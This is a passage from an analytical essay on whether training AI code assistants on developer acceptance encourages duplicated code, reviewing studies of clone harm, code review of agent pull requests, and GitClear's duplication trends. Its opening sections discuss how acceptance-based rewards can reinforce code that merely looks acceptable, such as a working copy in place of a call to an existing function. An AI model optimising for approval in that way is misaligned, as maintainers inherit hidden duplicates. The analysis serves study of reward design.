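Whether that total influences the model depends on how training assigns credit. If each suggestion is credited only with its own reward, the choice between the copy's opening line and the call depends on which is more likely to be accepted. Training still reinforces the later lines once a copy has begun. If the credit also includes the rewards for later suggestions, the opening line gets credit for the eleven that follow. Chitnis and colleagues compare these two methods for text and find that they can lead to different choices about when to make a suggestion. Cursor's allowance for further suggestions elsewhere in the code could matter here, but its effect on copying is unknown.

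### Whether the model knows the function exists

Whether acceptance favours duplication therefore depends on several conditions, most importantly whether the model has information about the shared function. A preference for short, safe edits can favour calling an existing function, but it works against creating a new one across several files. Developers' opinions of unfamiliar functions and any adjustment for length also matter.

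Suppose someone has written `order_discount`, but the model has the information it needs to call it in only 30% of the cases where it would be useful. With the chances of acceptance in the first table, a fully trained model calls the function in that 30% of cases and copies the rule in the other 70%. Raising the chance that developers accept the call from 0.70 to 0.90 would not change the number of copies, because the model already calls the function whenever it can. If the model had that information in 90% of cases, it would copy the rule in only 10%.

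When the model lacks the relevant information, the copy still receives a reward of 0.35, and training reinforces it. The developer's decision doesn't show that a better answer was available, so more data of the same kind would not help.

An inline assistant can miss a function in a file the developer hasn't opened, and the code in its prompt can encourage duplication. The prompt for Copilot's current inline model includes recently viewed pieces of code, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. If the rule exists only as twelve lines in the checkout code and the developer has just read them, the prompt may contain everything the model needs to repeat them.

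Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* that models often fail to use relevant code from other files even when it is in the prompt. In one of their examples, a program needs to place an order, and the model calls `processData`, a function in the current file, instead of the correct `processPurchase`, from an imported class. An acceptance reward might help with an obvious error like this, since a developer who notices it will reject the suggestion. It is less likely to help when the model writes a working copy of an existing function instead of calling it.

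Dai and colleagues trained their model on a different reward, which measures how closely the model's code resembles what a developer originally wrote. It gives up to twice as much credit when the names of functions, classes and variables also match. If the original refund module called `order_discount`, making the same call would score higher than repeating the rule. This teaches reuse only where the original developers practised it, and would favour pasting in a project where they had pasted the rule.

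The same applies to training a tool to find relevant code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* describes RLCoder, which rewards its search step for retrieving material that helps the model predict the code the developer originally wrote. The most useful material might be a function's definition if the developer called that function, or an existing block of code if the developer copied it.

A coding agent can search the repository, so the information it has depends partly on its own behaviour. Under the assumed acceptance probabilities, finding `order_discount` raises the average reward from 0.35 to 0.45, so training on acceptance favours searching. If developers accept the copy as readily as the call, searching no longer raises the reward.

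## Do developers notice duplication when they approve code?

A developer can't tell that the discount rule is a duplicate just by reading its twelve lines. They have to remember the checkout code or look for it.

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests from coding agents with those from people. They concluded that agents duplicate more existing code and that reviewers tend to overlook it. Their evidence is better for the first conclusion than for the second.

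### A redundancy score

The pull requests came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub that also includes human pull requests for comparison. Huang and colleagues kept 3,858 of them, all from popular Python projects. Redundancy took a lot of computing to measure, so they measured it in only 617, all from crewAI, the project with the most pull requests in the collection.

For each pull request they listed the functions that existed before the change and the functions that the change added. A tool called PyRef removed functions that the author had only moved or renamed. An embedding model then turned every function into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measured how similar the functions were. Functions that do the same job should score close to 1 even if their text differs, so the method can in principle find Type 4 clones. The score of a pull request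 *P* is its single closest match:

```
score(P) = max over new f, max over existing g, of cos( v(f), v(g) )
```

Suppose the refund pull request adds three functions, and their closest matches in the existing code have similarities of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.80. The pull request's score is the maximum, 0.80. Huang and colleagues used the maximum because one badly duplicated function can cause trouble by itself.

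The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for humans, a ratio of 1.87, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Conventional measures showed no sign of this problem across the larger set of projects, where agents and humans added about the same number of lines on average (23.8 and 23.0) and nearly all the changes had low complexity.

Both averages are surprisingly low for the *closest* match in a whole project. Many pull requests probably scored zero, perhaps because they added no functions, which Huang and colleagues do not discuss. If so, agents may score higher partly because they add functions more often. Adding more functions also raises the maximum, because each one is another chance of a close match.

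The score can also penalise developers for removing duplication. Huang and colleagues used PyRef to exclude moved and renamed functions, but they do not mention excluding extracted ones. If a developer extracts `order_discount` from the checkout, the new function closely resembles the old checkout code, and the pull request may look redundant. Twelve lines pasted into the middle of a long refund function might score lower, because the embedding summarises the whole function.

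Huang and colleagues checked only ten results by hand, to see whether PyRef had missed any refactoring. They set no threshold for how similar two functions must be to count as duplicates. They found that, in one project, agents' new functions resembled existing functions more than people's new functions did, but we don't know how many of the agents' functions could have been replaced with a call to an existing one.

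### Polite comments and missed copies

Huang and colleagues ran the human review comments from all 3,858 pull requests through a classifier that scores text for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutrality. Most comments were neutral, whether the code came from an agent or a person. Comments on agents' code were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's code, and less often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues summarise this as more neutral or positive emotion towards agents, which leaves out the sadness.

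The suggested explanation is that agents' code looks plausible, so reviewers relax and check whether it works but not whether it repeats existing code. This may be true, but the tone of review comments is a poor test of it. A reviewer who has spotted the copy can still write a neutral comment, such as "Please call `order_discount` here". Reviewers may also get less angry with software than with a colleague they expect to know better. And the classifier was trained on general English, so it may misread technical discussion.

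More seriously, the study never connects a duplicate with the review it received. Its two halves don't cover the same code, since the redundancy scores come from crewAI and the emotions from every project in the sample. A direct test would take pull requests with known duplicates and count how many of those duplicates the reviewers mentioned.

GitHub's 2026 guide for reviewers, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, says that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" such code. That claim goes further than the study, in which Huang and colleagues measured the tone of comments but did not ask anyone how they felt about approving the code.

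There is also some evidence that reviewers do not relax when they believe AI wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants scanned the labelled passages just as thoroughly and looked at them for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex code. However, each file was self-contained, so the study did not test whether reviewers notice code that duplicates a function elsewhere. A reviewer can read the whole refund module carefully without learning that the checkout contains the same rule.

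### What reviewers ask for

Some reviewers ask for reuse. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) used a program to check whether names in review comments refer to existing code outside the pull request. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% referred to such code. In one case, the entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function."

The program missed about 40% of such references, and about a fifth of those it flagged were wrong, so the true share may be nearer 9%. Not all of these references were requests for reuse. In a small sample of confirmed references, 68% of those on agents' pull requests directed the author to the existing item, which could mean reusing it, updating it or following its conventions. The figure was 79% on human pull requests, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

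Reviewers of human-written code have a longer record of objecting to duplication. For *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022), Han, Tahir and colleagues read 25,415 review comments, most of them selected by keyword, from four large open-source projects between 2014 and 2018. They found 1,539 discussions of code smells, which are signs that code needs restructuring, and 709 of these were about duplication. Reviewers recommended a specific remedy for duplication in 344 cases, and in 261 of them the remedy was to extract a function. Developers generally made the changes that reviewers asked for.

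So at least some reviewers will request EXTRACT, even though it means more changes to approve. But comments about smells of any kind made up less than 1% of all review comments in these projects. Han and colleagues' keyword search would have missed some, though probably not enough to make such comments common. Reviewers also knowingly let some duplication through. They suggested leaving 50 smells alone, and 34 of those were duplicates, about 5% of the duplication they raised.

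Neither study can show how much duplication reviewers miss, because that requires a count of the duplicates in the code they reviewed. If a hundred pull requests contain two needless copies and reviewers mention both, reuse will be a rare topic even though the reviewers missed nothing.

Studies of review comments on agents' code use categories too broad to show whether reviewers notice duplication. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort 19,007 comments into twelve themes. The largest was functionality, with 38.5% of comments, followed by restructuring, simplification and redundancy, with 14%. The second theme includes unused and unnecessary code as well as duplicated code. The keywords for functionality include "helper" and "utility", so a request to call an existing helper could be counted there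 instead. Comments about testing were significantly more common on rejected pull requests than on merged ones, but Haider and Zimmermann report no such difference for restructuring.

### Merging without discussion

Many pull requests from coding agents are merged without visible changes at the reviewer's request. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, manually inspected 717 of 9,799 agent pull requests that had at least one human comment. Of the 364 that were merged, 79.1% showed neither a round of feedback and revision nor a correction by the reviewer, and 15.4% showed one or the other.

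Someone may still have examined the code in the 288 merges without visible feedback. Codex accounts for 165 of them, and developers often open pull requests from Codex and Cursor under their own names, so they may have corrected the agent before anyone else saw the result. Other evidence suggests that AI code gets more scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. However, it also cites work showing that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review at all.

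Rejection is an equally imprecise signal. Among the 353 rejected pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 35.7% had a visible technical failure, such as failing tests. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons of process, such as inactivity or a newer version of the same work, and 33.1% gave no visible reason. "Duplicate" is one of the reasons for rejection, but it means that another pull request already does the same job. A model trained to avoid rejection would learn much more about how projects manage their queues of pull requests than about broken code.

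Reviewers may even object to the changes that would remove duplication. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), but 54% also named a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said the agent had changed more than they requested. An agent that reorganised the checkout when asked for a refund module could easily attract the last complaint, whereas COPY stays within the request.

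### What pressing Tab measures

GitHub researchers made the early case for judging inline suggestions by how often developers accept them. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) surveyed Copilot users about their productivity and matched 2,047 responses to usage records. Acceptance rate predicted the users' answers better than any other measure the researchers tried, including how many accepted suggestions were still unchanged after periods from 30 seconds to 10 minutes.

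Acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with how productive people felt, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in that measure (0.24² ≈ 0.058). Ziegler and colleagues recommended acceptance rate for coarse monitoring and warned that finer questions needed other methods. They did not measure code quality. A developer who gets a working discount rule in a second will feel productive whether or not it duplicates one already in the shop's code.

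Much of the variation in acceptance has little to do with the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* examined 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and found that developers accepted more when they or their project had accepted more before, when suggestions came at longer intervals, and when there was less code before the cursor. A model built on such features predicted the decision correctly 92% of the time on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions. Two of its most important inputs were the developer's past acceptance rate and the editor version, which stood in for the version of the language model.

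Developers who accept nearly every suggestion should mostly add noise to the reward without favouring duplicated code. They accept both duplicated code and calls to shared functions, so the model can't learn from their approvals which is better. The more such developers there are, the more the training depends on the few who distinguish between the two.

An experiment with students suggests that people can accept code suggestions with little attention. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in an introductory programming course an assistant that occasionally made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as `count--` where the program needed `count++`. Students who pressed Tab more often also accepted more of the wrong lines, with a correlation of 0.73. This is partly expected, since anyone who accepts everything will also accept the errors, and results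 from beginners may not apply to professionals. But these errors were visible in a single line on the screen, whereas a developer can't see from a suggestion alone that it duplicates code in another file.

Professional developers also miss problems in code they accept. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* and found that 99.1% had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases. A bug eventually becomes noticeable when the program misbehaves, but the copied discount rule gives correct refunds until somebody changes the original.

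Developers' edits just after accepting a suggestion are also better evidence of whether it works than of where it belongs. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers, who abandoned 31% of them within fifteen minutes. A language model classified 56% of the edits as changing what the code did, 14% as improving quality (for example, by fixing syntax or adding comments), 10% as adjusting details such as names and values, and 9% as removing the suggestion. Replacing a copy with a call to shared code could fall under quality or removal, but the study has no separate category for it.

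None of these studies offered the same developer both a working copy of existing code and a call to the existing function, then recorded which they accepted. The effect of training on accepted suggestions depends on that choice. Testing it could also help improve the product, because developers seem to benefit from having alternatives. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites an experiment in which encouraging developers to look beyond the first suggestion improved the code they adopted without slowing them down.

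### Catching copies before the merge

Reviewers of a pull request are better placed to notice duplication than a developer pressing Tab, because they see the whole change and can search the project before approving it. GitHub advises them to check whether each new helper function in an agent's pull request duplicates an existing one and, if so, to block the merge until the author has consolidated the two. It warns that agents will otherwise find the duplicate and copy it again.

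Software can do part of this search. A linter, a program that checks code for known problems, can flag the twelve lines if it includes a clone detector, although it may miss a rewritten version of the rule. AI reviewers can look for similar purpose as well as similar text. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's review service also examines the code around a change. GitHub suggests instructing Copilot's reviewer to point out new utilities so that someone can check them for duplication. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* explains that the reviewer can also use a pattern it flagged in one part of a project in later reviews. Any of these tools can catch the discount rule only if its search reaches the checkout module.

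These checks protect the project, but they correct the model only if their results affect the reward. If a company rewarded an agent for the merge alone, an agent that copied the rule and replaced the copy after a complaint would get the same reward as one that called `order_discount` from the start. The gap between review and reward is even wider for inline suggestions, because Cursor's model may already have learned from the acceptance by the time a reviewer rejects the copy the next morning.

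## When does duplicated code do harm?

A second copy of the discount rule does harm when someone changes one copy, the other needs the same change, and nobody makes it. If the rule never changes, or if whoever changes it remembers both copies, the duplicate does little harm. Research on code written by people suggests that most clones never cause a known bug. Clones are dangerous when they have to change together and the person changing one doesn't know the other exists.

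### Accidental and deliberate differences

Suppose the shop introduces a student bonus. A developer adds two lines to the checkout but doesn't know that the refund module contains the same rule, so students who return goods get too much money back. A second shop, as a gesture of goodwill, ignores the first-purchase bonus when it calculates refunds, so a developer deliberately deletes the two lines for that bonus from the refund copy.

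Both shops now have Type 3 clones that differ by two lines. A clone detector reports both in the same way, although the difference is a bug in the first shop and deliberate in the second. You can sometimes tell which it is from the project's history. If someone later adds the student bonus to the refund module, its absence was probably an oversight. But Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009) point out in *Do Code Clones Matter?* that an unnoticed oversight leaves the same history as a deliberate difference, so they asked the developers whether differences were intentional.

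### What developers said about their own clones

Juergens and colleagues examined three C# programs at the reinsurance company Munich Re, a 17-year-old Cobol program at a life insurer, and Sysiphus, an open-source Java program. Their tool searched for passages of at least ten statements (twenty in Cobol) that matched except for a few added, missing or changed statements. The researchers removed false matches by hand and showed the differences in the remaining matches to the programs' developers, who judged whether each difference was intentional and, if not, whether it was a fault.

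The results come in clone groups, which are sets of passages that are clones of one another:

| Clone groups | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,427 | |
| Copies differ | 724 | 51% |
| Difference was unintentional | 203 | 28% |
| Difference was a fault | 107 | 53% |

The paper gives 52% and 50% for the first and last shares because it averages the five systems' percentages. The total of 1,427 is partly an estimate, since the researchers checked only a quarter of the exact clones by hand.

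Of the 107 faults, 17 could crash the program or lose data, 44 caused wrong behaviour that users could see, and 46 had effects that users would not notice. In Sysiphus, for example, a developer had added a check for a missing value to one copy but not the other, which could still crash.

The true number of faults may be higher. Developers called a difference a fault only if they were completely sure, and the researchers treated doubtful cases as intentional and harmless. Nobody looked for faults among the intentional differences. The original developers of the Cobol system were unavailable, and the current ones rated only 68 of its 151 groups with differences.

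The tool also generally ignored names and fixed values when it compared statements. If a colleague raised the maximum discount from 40 to 60 only in the checkout, the two copies would probably still have counted as identical.

The study is weaker evidence that cloned code is worse than other code. Juergens and colleagues found an average of 48 faults per thousand lines of code that differed between copies, which is within the published range of 0.1 to 50 they cite for software in general. Because they counted only those differing lines, the comparison is weak evidence about clones as a whole. The study does establish that developers often miss changes to copies, and that about half of the misses they recognised were faults.

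The Cobol developers made fewer such mistakes. They told the researchers that copying was so common in their system that they routinely searched for duplicates before changing anything. In their system, 10% of the differing groups were unintentional, compared with 29% to 37% in the other systems. The gap is probably smaller, because the 10% appears to include 83 unrated groups in the total. Excluding them would raise it to 22%.

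### Copying a bug

Copying can also spread a bug that nobody has found yet. If the checkout rule is wrong when someone copies it into the refund module, whoever discovers the mistake has to fix it in both places.

In *Bug Propagation through Code Cloning*, Mondal, Roy and Schneider searched the histories of four open-source Java programs for this pattern. They looked for commits (saved sets of changes) that fixed a bug by changing two clones in the same way. If at least one of the clones had not changed since it was created, they concluded that the bug was already present when the code was copied.

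Across the four programs studied, 4.8% of the Type 1 clones involved in bug fixes contained a copied bug, as did 12.8% of Type 2 and 16.2% of Type 3. The highest reported share, 33%, comes from a single program, where 4 of 12 Type 2 clones contained one. Among all clones, including those that no bug fix touched, copied bugs affected about 1% of Types 2 and 3 and less than 0.1% of Type 1.

Mondal, Roy and Schneider also conclude that copied bugs occur mainly in clones that developers create together in one commit, rather than in copies of older code. However, 133 of the 158 pairs they found came from one program, Carol. In the other three programs, 13 pairs first appeared together and 12 involved a copy of older code, as when an assistant copies the checkout rule.

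These figures leave out the worst outcome, in which somebody fixes a bug in the checkout but leaves it in the refund module. The method detects a copied bug only if developers fixed both copies at the same time.

### How often do clones cause trouble?

Rahman, Bird and Devanbu studied four open-source projects and found that most bugs had no significant link to cloned code, according to Wagner and colleagues. Cloned code in those projects was less prone to defects than other code, and its bugs took about as much effort to fix.

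One reason is that many clones never change. *Evaluating Code Clone Genealogies at Release Level* (Saha, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2010) traced clone groups through successive releases of 17 open-source programs in four languages. On average, about 67% of the groups went through their whole history with no changes except to layout and names, so there were no updates for developers to miss in the other copies. In about another 24%, developers updated all the copies in the same way.

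Other clones disappear before they can do much damage. *An Empirical Study of Code Clone Genealogies* (Kim, Sazawal and colleagues, 2005) followed clone groups through the commits of two small Java programs, Carol and dnsjava. In Carol, 53 of 109 groups disappeared during the 26 months studied, and three-quarters of those had lasted 42 days on average. In dnsjava, 31 of 49 groups disappeared, and about half of those had lasted an average of five days. Kim and colleagues conclude that merging every clone as soon as it appears would waste effort.

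However, a group can "disappear" in this study without anyone removing a copy. Of the ended histories that Kim and colleagues inspected, 26% in Carol and 56% in dnsjava ended because the copies had changed in different ways and no longer matched. Some of those differences may have been deliberate, and others may have been changes that developers missed in some copies. The researchers didn't ask the developers, so a group's short life is weaker evidence that the copies were harmless than it appears.

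Saha and colleagues found that clones lived much longer, with about 70% of clone groups surviving to the last release they examined. This is partly because a study of releases misses any clone that developers create and remove between releases. On average, 23% of the surviving groups were also new, dating from the last five releases.

In *An Empirical Study on Inconsistent Changes to Code Clones at Release Level*, Bettenburg, Shang and colleagues studied releases because, they argue, users never encounter the clones that developers make while experimenting. They examined 22 releases of Apache Mina, a Java networking library, and 50 releases of the text editor jEdit. After removing false matches, they had 458 cases in which someone had changed one clone and not the others. Seven of these, or 1.5%, had introduced a bug.

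Each of the seven bugs came from a missed change. In Mina, a developer fixed a crash in the method that writes text to a buffer but didn't fix the matching method that reads it until one release later. In jEdit, someone removed a beep from the command that jumps to the next folded section of text but not from the one that jumps to the previous section. Developers fixed five of the seven within about two months. The other two, a missing Mac keyboard shortcut and an unwanted request for keyboard focus in a dialog box, lasted 321 and 530 days.

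The figure of 1.5% is probably too low. The three researchers who judged the changes were not experts on either program, and they counted a bug only if someone had later corrected the other copy. They suspected two more bugs but found no reports to confirm them. Even so, the low figure makes sense. 41% of the long-lived clones in Mina and 64% in jEdit changed independently of each other, so most differences between them were probably intended.

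### When a copy is the better choice

Programmers sometimes copy code because they expect the two versions to develop separately. *"Cloning considered harmful" considered harmful* (Kapser and Godfrey, 2008) describes eleven patterns of copying and explains when each makes sense.

A programmer who writes a driver for a new device may start from a copy of the driver for a similar one. Extending the old driver instead would mean testing it again on old hardware that may be hard to find. Linux developers copied a disk driver for Atari machines and then again for Sun machines. Developers of the Apache web server copied the module that manages its processes so that they could try to make it faster while users who wanted stability kept the original.

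Kapser and Godfrey also cite work on financial software, where a mistake can cost far more than maintenance. Changing shared code there means retesting everything that depends on it, while changing a copy affects only one product. In another project they cite, programmers removed much of the duplication from a web application and then had to test far more of it after a single change.

Kapser examined random samples of clones from Apache and the spreadsheet program Gnumeric to see how common good copies are. The paper's abstract reports that as many as 71% were good for the program, the highest of four results. The others were 57%, 42% and 33%, depending on the program and the minimum length of a clone. A single judge, who was also an author, decided which clones were good.

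The results for particular patterns are more useful here:

| Pattern | Judged good | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Separate versions for different operating systems | 19 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Copy adapted to a different task | 46 of 61 | 14 of 61 |
| Copy with only names or values changed | 21 of 79 | 57 of 79 |
| Exact copy of a passage | 6 of 33 | 25 of 33 |

The copied discount rule belongs in one of the last two rows. Kapser and Godfrey usually considered such copies harmful because a simple shared function could replace them. They approved of adapted copies mainly where the differences were spread throughout the code and a shared version would have been hard to understand.

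This is close to Metz's argument that the wrong abstraction costs more than duplication. Metz describes a gradual process. One programmer replaces two similar passages with a shared function. Later, a colleague needs something slightly different and, rather than question the existing function, adds a parameter and a condition. After several such additions, a call to the shop's function might look like this:

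```
order_discount(order, customer, date, country, promotion, for_refund)
```

Each caller now depends on conditions that exist for the others, and a change for one country can break refunds in another. Metz recommends copying the shared code back into each caller, deleting what that caller doesn't need, and then looking for a better way to share what remains.

The argument depends on a mistaken copy being easier to undo than a mistaken abstraction. This is often true when programmers know where the copies are, because they can compare them and merge what has stayed the same. But they won't merge a copy they don't know about. Kapser and Godfrey add that copies can become harder to merge over time, as more of the program comes to depend on them and their differences grow.

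Many programmers follow the rule of three, tolerating a second copy and extracting a shared function only when a third use appears. Two passages may look alike by coincidence, and a third makes it clearer which parts they have in common. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues gives this some support. They watched programmers discover a good abstraction by copying code, changing it and only then noticing what stayed the same.

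The custom is less suitable for the discount rule. The refund module has to calculate the same discount that the checkout gave, so two uses are enough to justify a shared function. The custom also depends on somebody counting the copies. If an assistant writes the rule afresh each time, the developer who accepts the third copy may not know about the other two.

In *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!*, Godfrey and Kapser (2021) accept that copying can make programs larger, more fragile and more prone to bugs, but they call the belief that it is always harmful "itself harmful". They recommend that, before removing a clone, a team consider what the developer intended, how great the risk is and how to reduce it. They also want researchers to pay more attention to how developers think about copying, since code alone often doesn't reveal the reason for it.

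### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Juergens and colleagues | Clone groups whose copies differ | 15% contained a fault |
| Wagner and colleagues | Type 3 clone groups | 9% had a documented fault |
| Bettenburg and colleagues | Changes to one clone but not the others | 1.5% introduced a bug |
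| Rahman, Bird and Devanbu | Reported bugs | Most had no significant link to clones |

The first and last rows are compatible. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs and 50 of them come from missed changes to clones. Then 95% of the bugs have nothing to do with clones, but the 50 could still be half of all the changes that developers missed.

The studies also looked at different types of clone. Saha and colleagues' tool detected only Types 1 and 2, so it couldn't match copies once someone had added a line to one of them. Wagner and colleagues concentrated on Type 3, where missed additions would appear, but their minimum length of twenty units of code would have excluded the twelve-line discount rule.

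The choice of measure can reverse whether cloned code appears more stable than other code, even with the same programs and clone detector. In *An Empirical Study of the Impacts of Clones in Software Maintenance*, Mondal, Rahman and colleagues applied two published methods to five programs. One method compares how often developers modify cloned code and other code, and the other compares how recently they last changed each. The methods gave opposite results for every program except the smallest.

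In jEdit, developers modified cloned code about a third as often as other code, which suggests that the cloned code was stable. But it was younger than the rest of the code in 44% of the files that contained clones and older in 9%, which suggests the opposite. Both results could be correct, since newly pasted code is young even if nobody edits it. Neither method measures whether developers forgot to apply a change to a copy.

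Wagner and colleagues come closest to explaining why some teams forget more than others. They studied three Java systems at a German engineering company, linked the clones to recorded bugs and interviewed the project leaders. Their paper gives 17% as the share of Type 3 groups with a documented fault, but its table lists 10 of 107 groups, or 9%. The differences between the systems are more informative:

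| System | How the team kept track of copies | Changed clones updated together | Type 3 groups with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No particular method | 58% | 33% |
| B | A tool that warned of duplicates during editing | 89% | 5% |
| C | Discussion of each change before making it | 92% | 3% |

Team C had no special knowledge of clones, but its members talked about what else a change would affect. The two teams without editor warnings wanted them and said the duplication reports from the automated build came too late.

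Three systems are too few to prove that awareness made the difference. System A also released monthly, while the others released about every three months, and there were only ten faulty groups across all three. But the pattern is consistent with the Cobol developers' habit of searching for duplicates, and awareness may explain why clones do more damage in some projects than in others.

Wagner and colleagues offer another, less convincing sign of awareness. All 48 of the Type 2 groups with a documented fault became Type 3 groups when developers fixed the fault, and none had another documented fault afterwards. They infer that the developers had made every necessary fix. But copies remain Type 2 if a developer adds the same lines to both, and become Type 3 only if the fix differs between them, perhaps because one copy didn't need it or because someone missed it and no user has complained yet.

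### Which copies should a reward count?

A copy is worth discouraging when it is likely to cost more than the shared function that would replace it. Suppose that both copies will need the same change *n* times, and that each time there is a probability *m* that the developer misses the second copy. A missed change costs *H* hours, and repeating a change in the second copy costs *e* hours. Creating the shared function costs *X* hours, and there is a probability *d* that the two uses drift apart, in which case untangling them costs *W* hours. The expected costs are:

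```
copy:              n × (m × H + (1 − m) × e)
shared function:   X + d × W
```

The table below uses illustrative times of 20 hours for a missed change, half an hour for a repeated change, 3 hours for extraction and 15 hours for untangling.

| Situation | *n* | *m* | *d* | Copy | Shared function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rule, and nobody knows about the second copy | 2 | 50% | 20% | 20.5 hours | 6 hours |
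| Discount rule, and the editor warns about copies | 2 | 5% | 20% | about 3 hours | 6 hours |
| A rule that never changes | 0 | Any | 0% | 0 hours | 3 hours |
| A driver copied for a new device | 1 | 50% | 90% | about 10 hours | 16.5 hours |

Only the first copy is clearly a mistake. It lasts long enough to need changes, it has to stay in step with the original, and the people changing the original don't know the copy exists. If any of these conditions fails, copying may take less work overall. If `order_discount` already exists, calling it avoids the three hours of extraction, so a copy is harder to defend than it would be if no such function existed.

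Results from Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of how many human-made clones would meet the first two conditions. Of the 158 clone groups in their two programs, 56 lasted for more than twenty of the versions examined. In 39 of those 56, developers had at some point made the same change to all the copies. But the researchers judged that standard refactoring could not easily remove 28 of the 39, often because of the limits of Java at the time. The remaining 11 groups, 7% of the total, were long-lived, had to change together and were reasonably easy to merge. The proportion could be higher in a language that makes it easier to share code.

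The biggest difference between code from assistants and the code in these studies may be whether the developer knows that another copy exists. A person who copies twelve lines from the checkout has seen the original, and can mention it in a comment or remember it when the rule changes. The Linux programmers who copied the disk driver named the original file in each new version. A developer who accepts the same twelve lines from an assistant may never learn that the checkout contains them. If so, a larger share of these copies would meet the third condition, and the older studies' rates of harm would be too low for code from assistants. None of these studies tested this, because they all examined clones that people made.

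A reward computed when the developer presses Tab cannot account for these conditions. How long a copy lasts and whether it has to change with the original become clear only later, and the code gives only indirect evidence of what the developer knows, such as a comment that names the other copy. The kind of copy is visible immediately but is an imperfect guide to harm. Kapser and Godfrey most often wanted to merge exact and renamed copies, yet exact copies were the least likely to contain a copied bug in the four programs that Mondal, Roy and Schneider studied. A better early sign is whether the two passages express the same rule, so that changing one would make the other wrong. Judging that requires knowing what the code is for, as well as how similar the passages look.

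## Has duplication risen where AI writes code?

Duplicated code has become much more common in GitClear's records of several hundred million code changes. But when researchers compared projects that adopted AI tools with similar projects that didn't, they found little or no rise in the share of duplicated code. Both results can be right, because GitClear and the researchers measured different things.

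### What GitClear counts

GitClear, which sells code analytics, has reported on these trends every year since 2024. GitClear (2024), the report in which Harding and Kloster described the conflict between suggestion algorithms and maintainers, sorts code changes into seven categories, including added, moved and copied lines. GitClear's later reports also count duplicated blocks.

| What GitClear counts | Definition | Example from the shop |
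|---|---|---|
| Added line | A new line, as opposed to a small change to an existing one | The call to `order_discount` |
| Moved line | A line cut from one place and pasted into a new file or another function | The twelve lines, when a developer extracts them from the checkout |
| Copied line | The same line committed to several files or functions at once | The rule, when an agent writes it into a refund module and an invoice module in one commit |
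| Duplicated block | Five or more meaningful lines in a row that repeat | The twelve lines in both the checkout and the refund module |

GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of reuse, because a programmer usually has to move code into a shared function before calling it from a second place. This measure misses reuse when a programmer calls a function that already exists, and it can count thousands of lines as reused when files are only moved into new folders.

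The count of copied lines also misses the most important kind of duplication here, when an assistant repeats a rule that has been in the checkout code for years. The commit contains only one copy, so GitClear counts the lines as added, not copied. The count of duplicated blocks is better suited to finding these repeats.

### The trends

According to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, moved lines fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10% in 2025, while copied lines rose from 8% to 18%. The 2025 figures may be forecasts, because they come from GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), which covers 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024 and includes projections for 2025.

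The share of moved lines can fall because people write more code of other kinds, even if they refactor as much as before, but this probably doesn't account for the whole fall. A team that changes 100 lines a day and moves 25 of them has a moved share of 25%. If it keeps moving 25 while its other changes triple from 75 to 225, the share falls to 10%. Total changes would have to grow to two and a half times their old level, and GitClear estimates that the median developer's output rose by only 9% between 2022 and 2025. The total may have grown faster than the median, because the heaviest AI users produce several times as much code as non-users. Extra code of other kinds can't explain the rise in copied lines, since it would have lowered their share.

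The latest study, which GitClear carried out with GitKraken, a maker of tools for managing code changes, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives its main results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks | +81% |
| Moved code | −70% |
| Updates to, or removals of, code last touched over 12 months ago | −74% |
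| Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Code that hides errors instead of dealing with them | +47% |

The fall in function calls is the result that bears most directly on the choice between COPY and CALL. Calls would fall if assistants were writing rules out again where developers used to call a function, but also if new code contained more material that calls few functions, such as page layouts or long tables of data.

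The data start in 2023, although LeadDev describes the comparison as being with pre-AI times. GitHub had released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, so the 2023 baseline already includes some AI-written code. The rise since before AI assistants could be larger than 81%.

### Whose commits are they?

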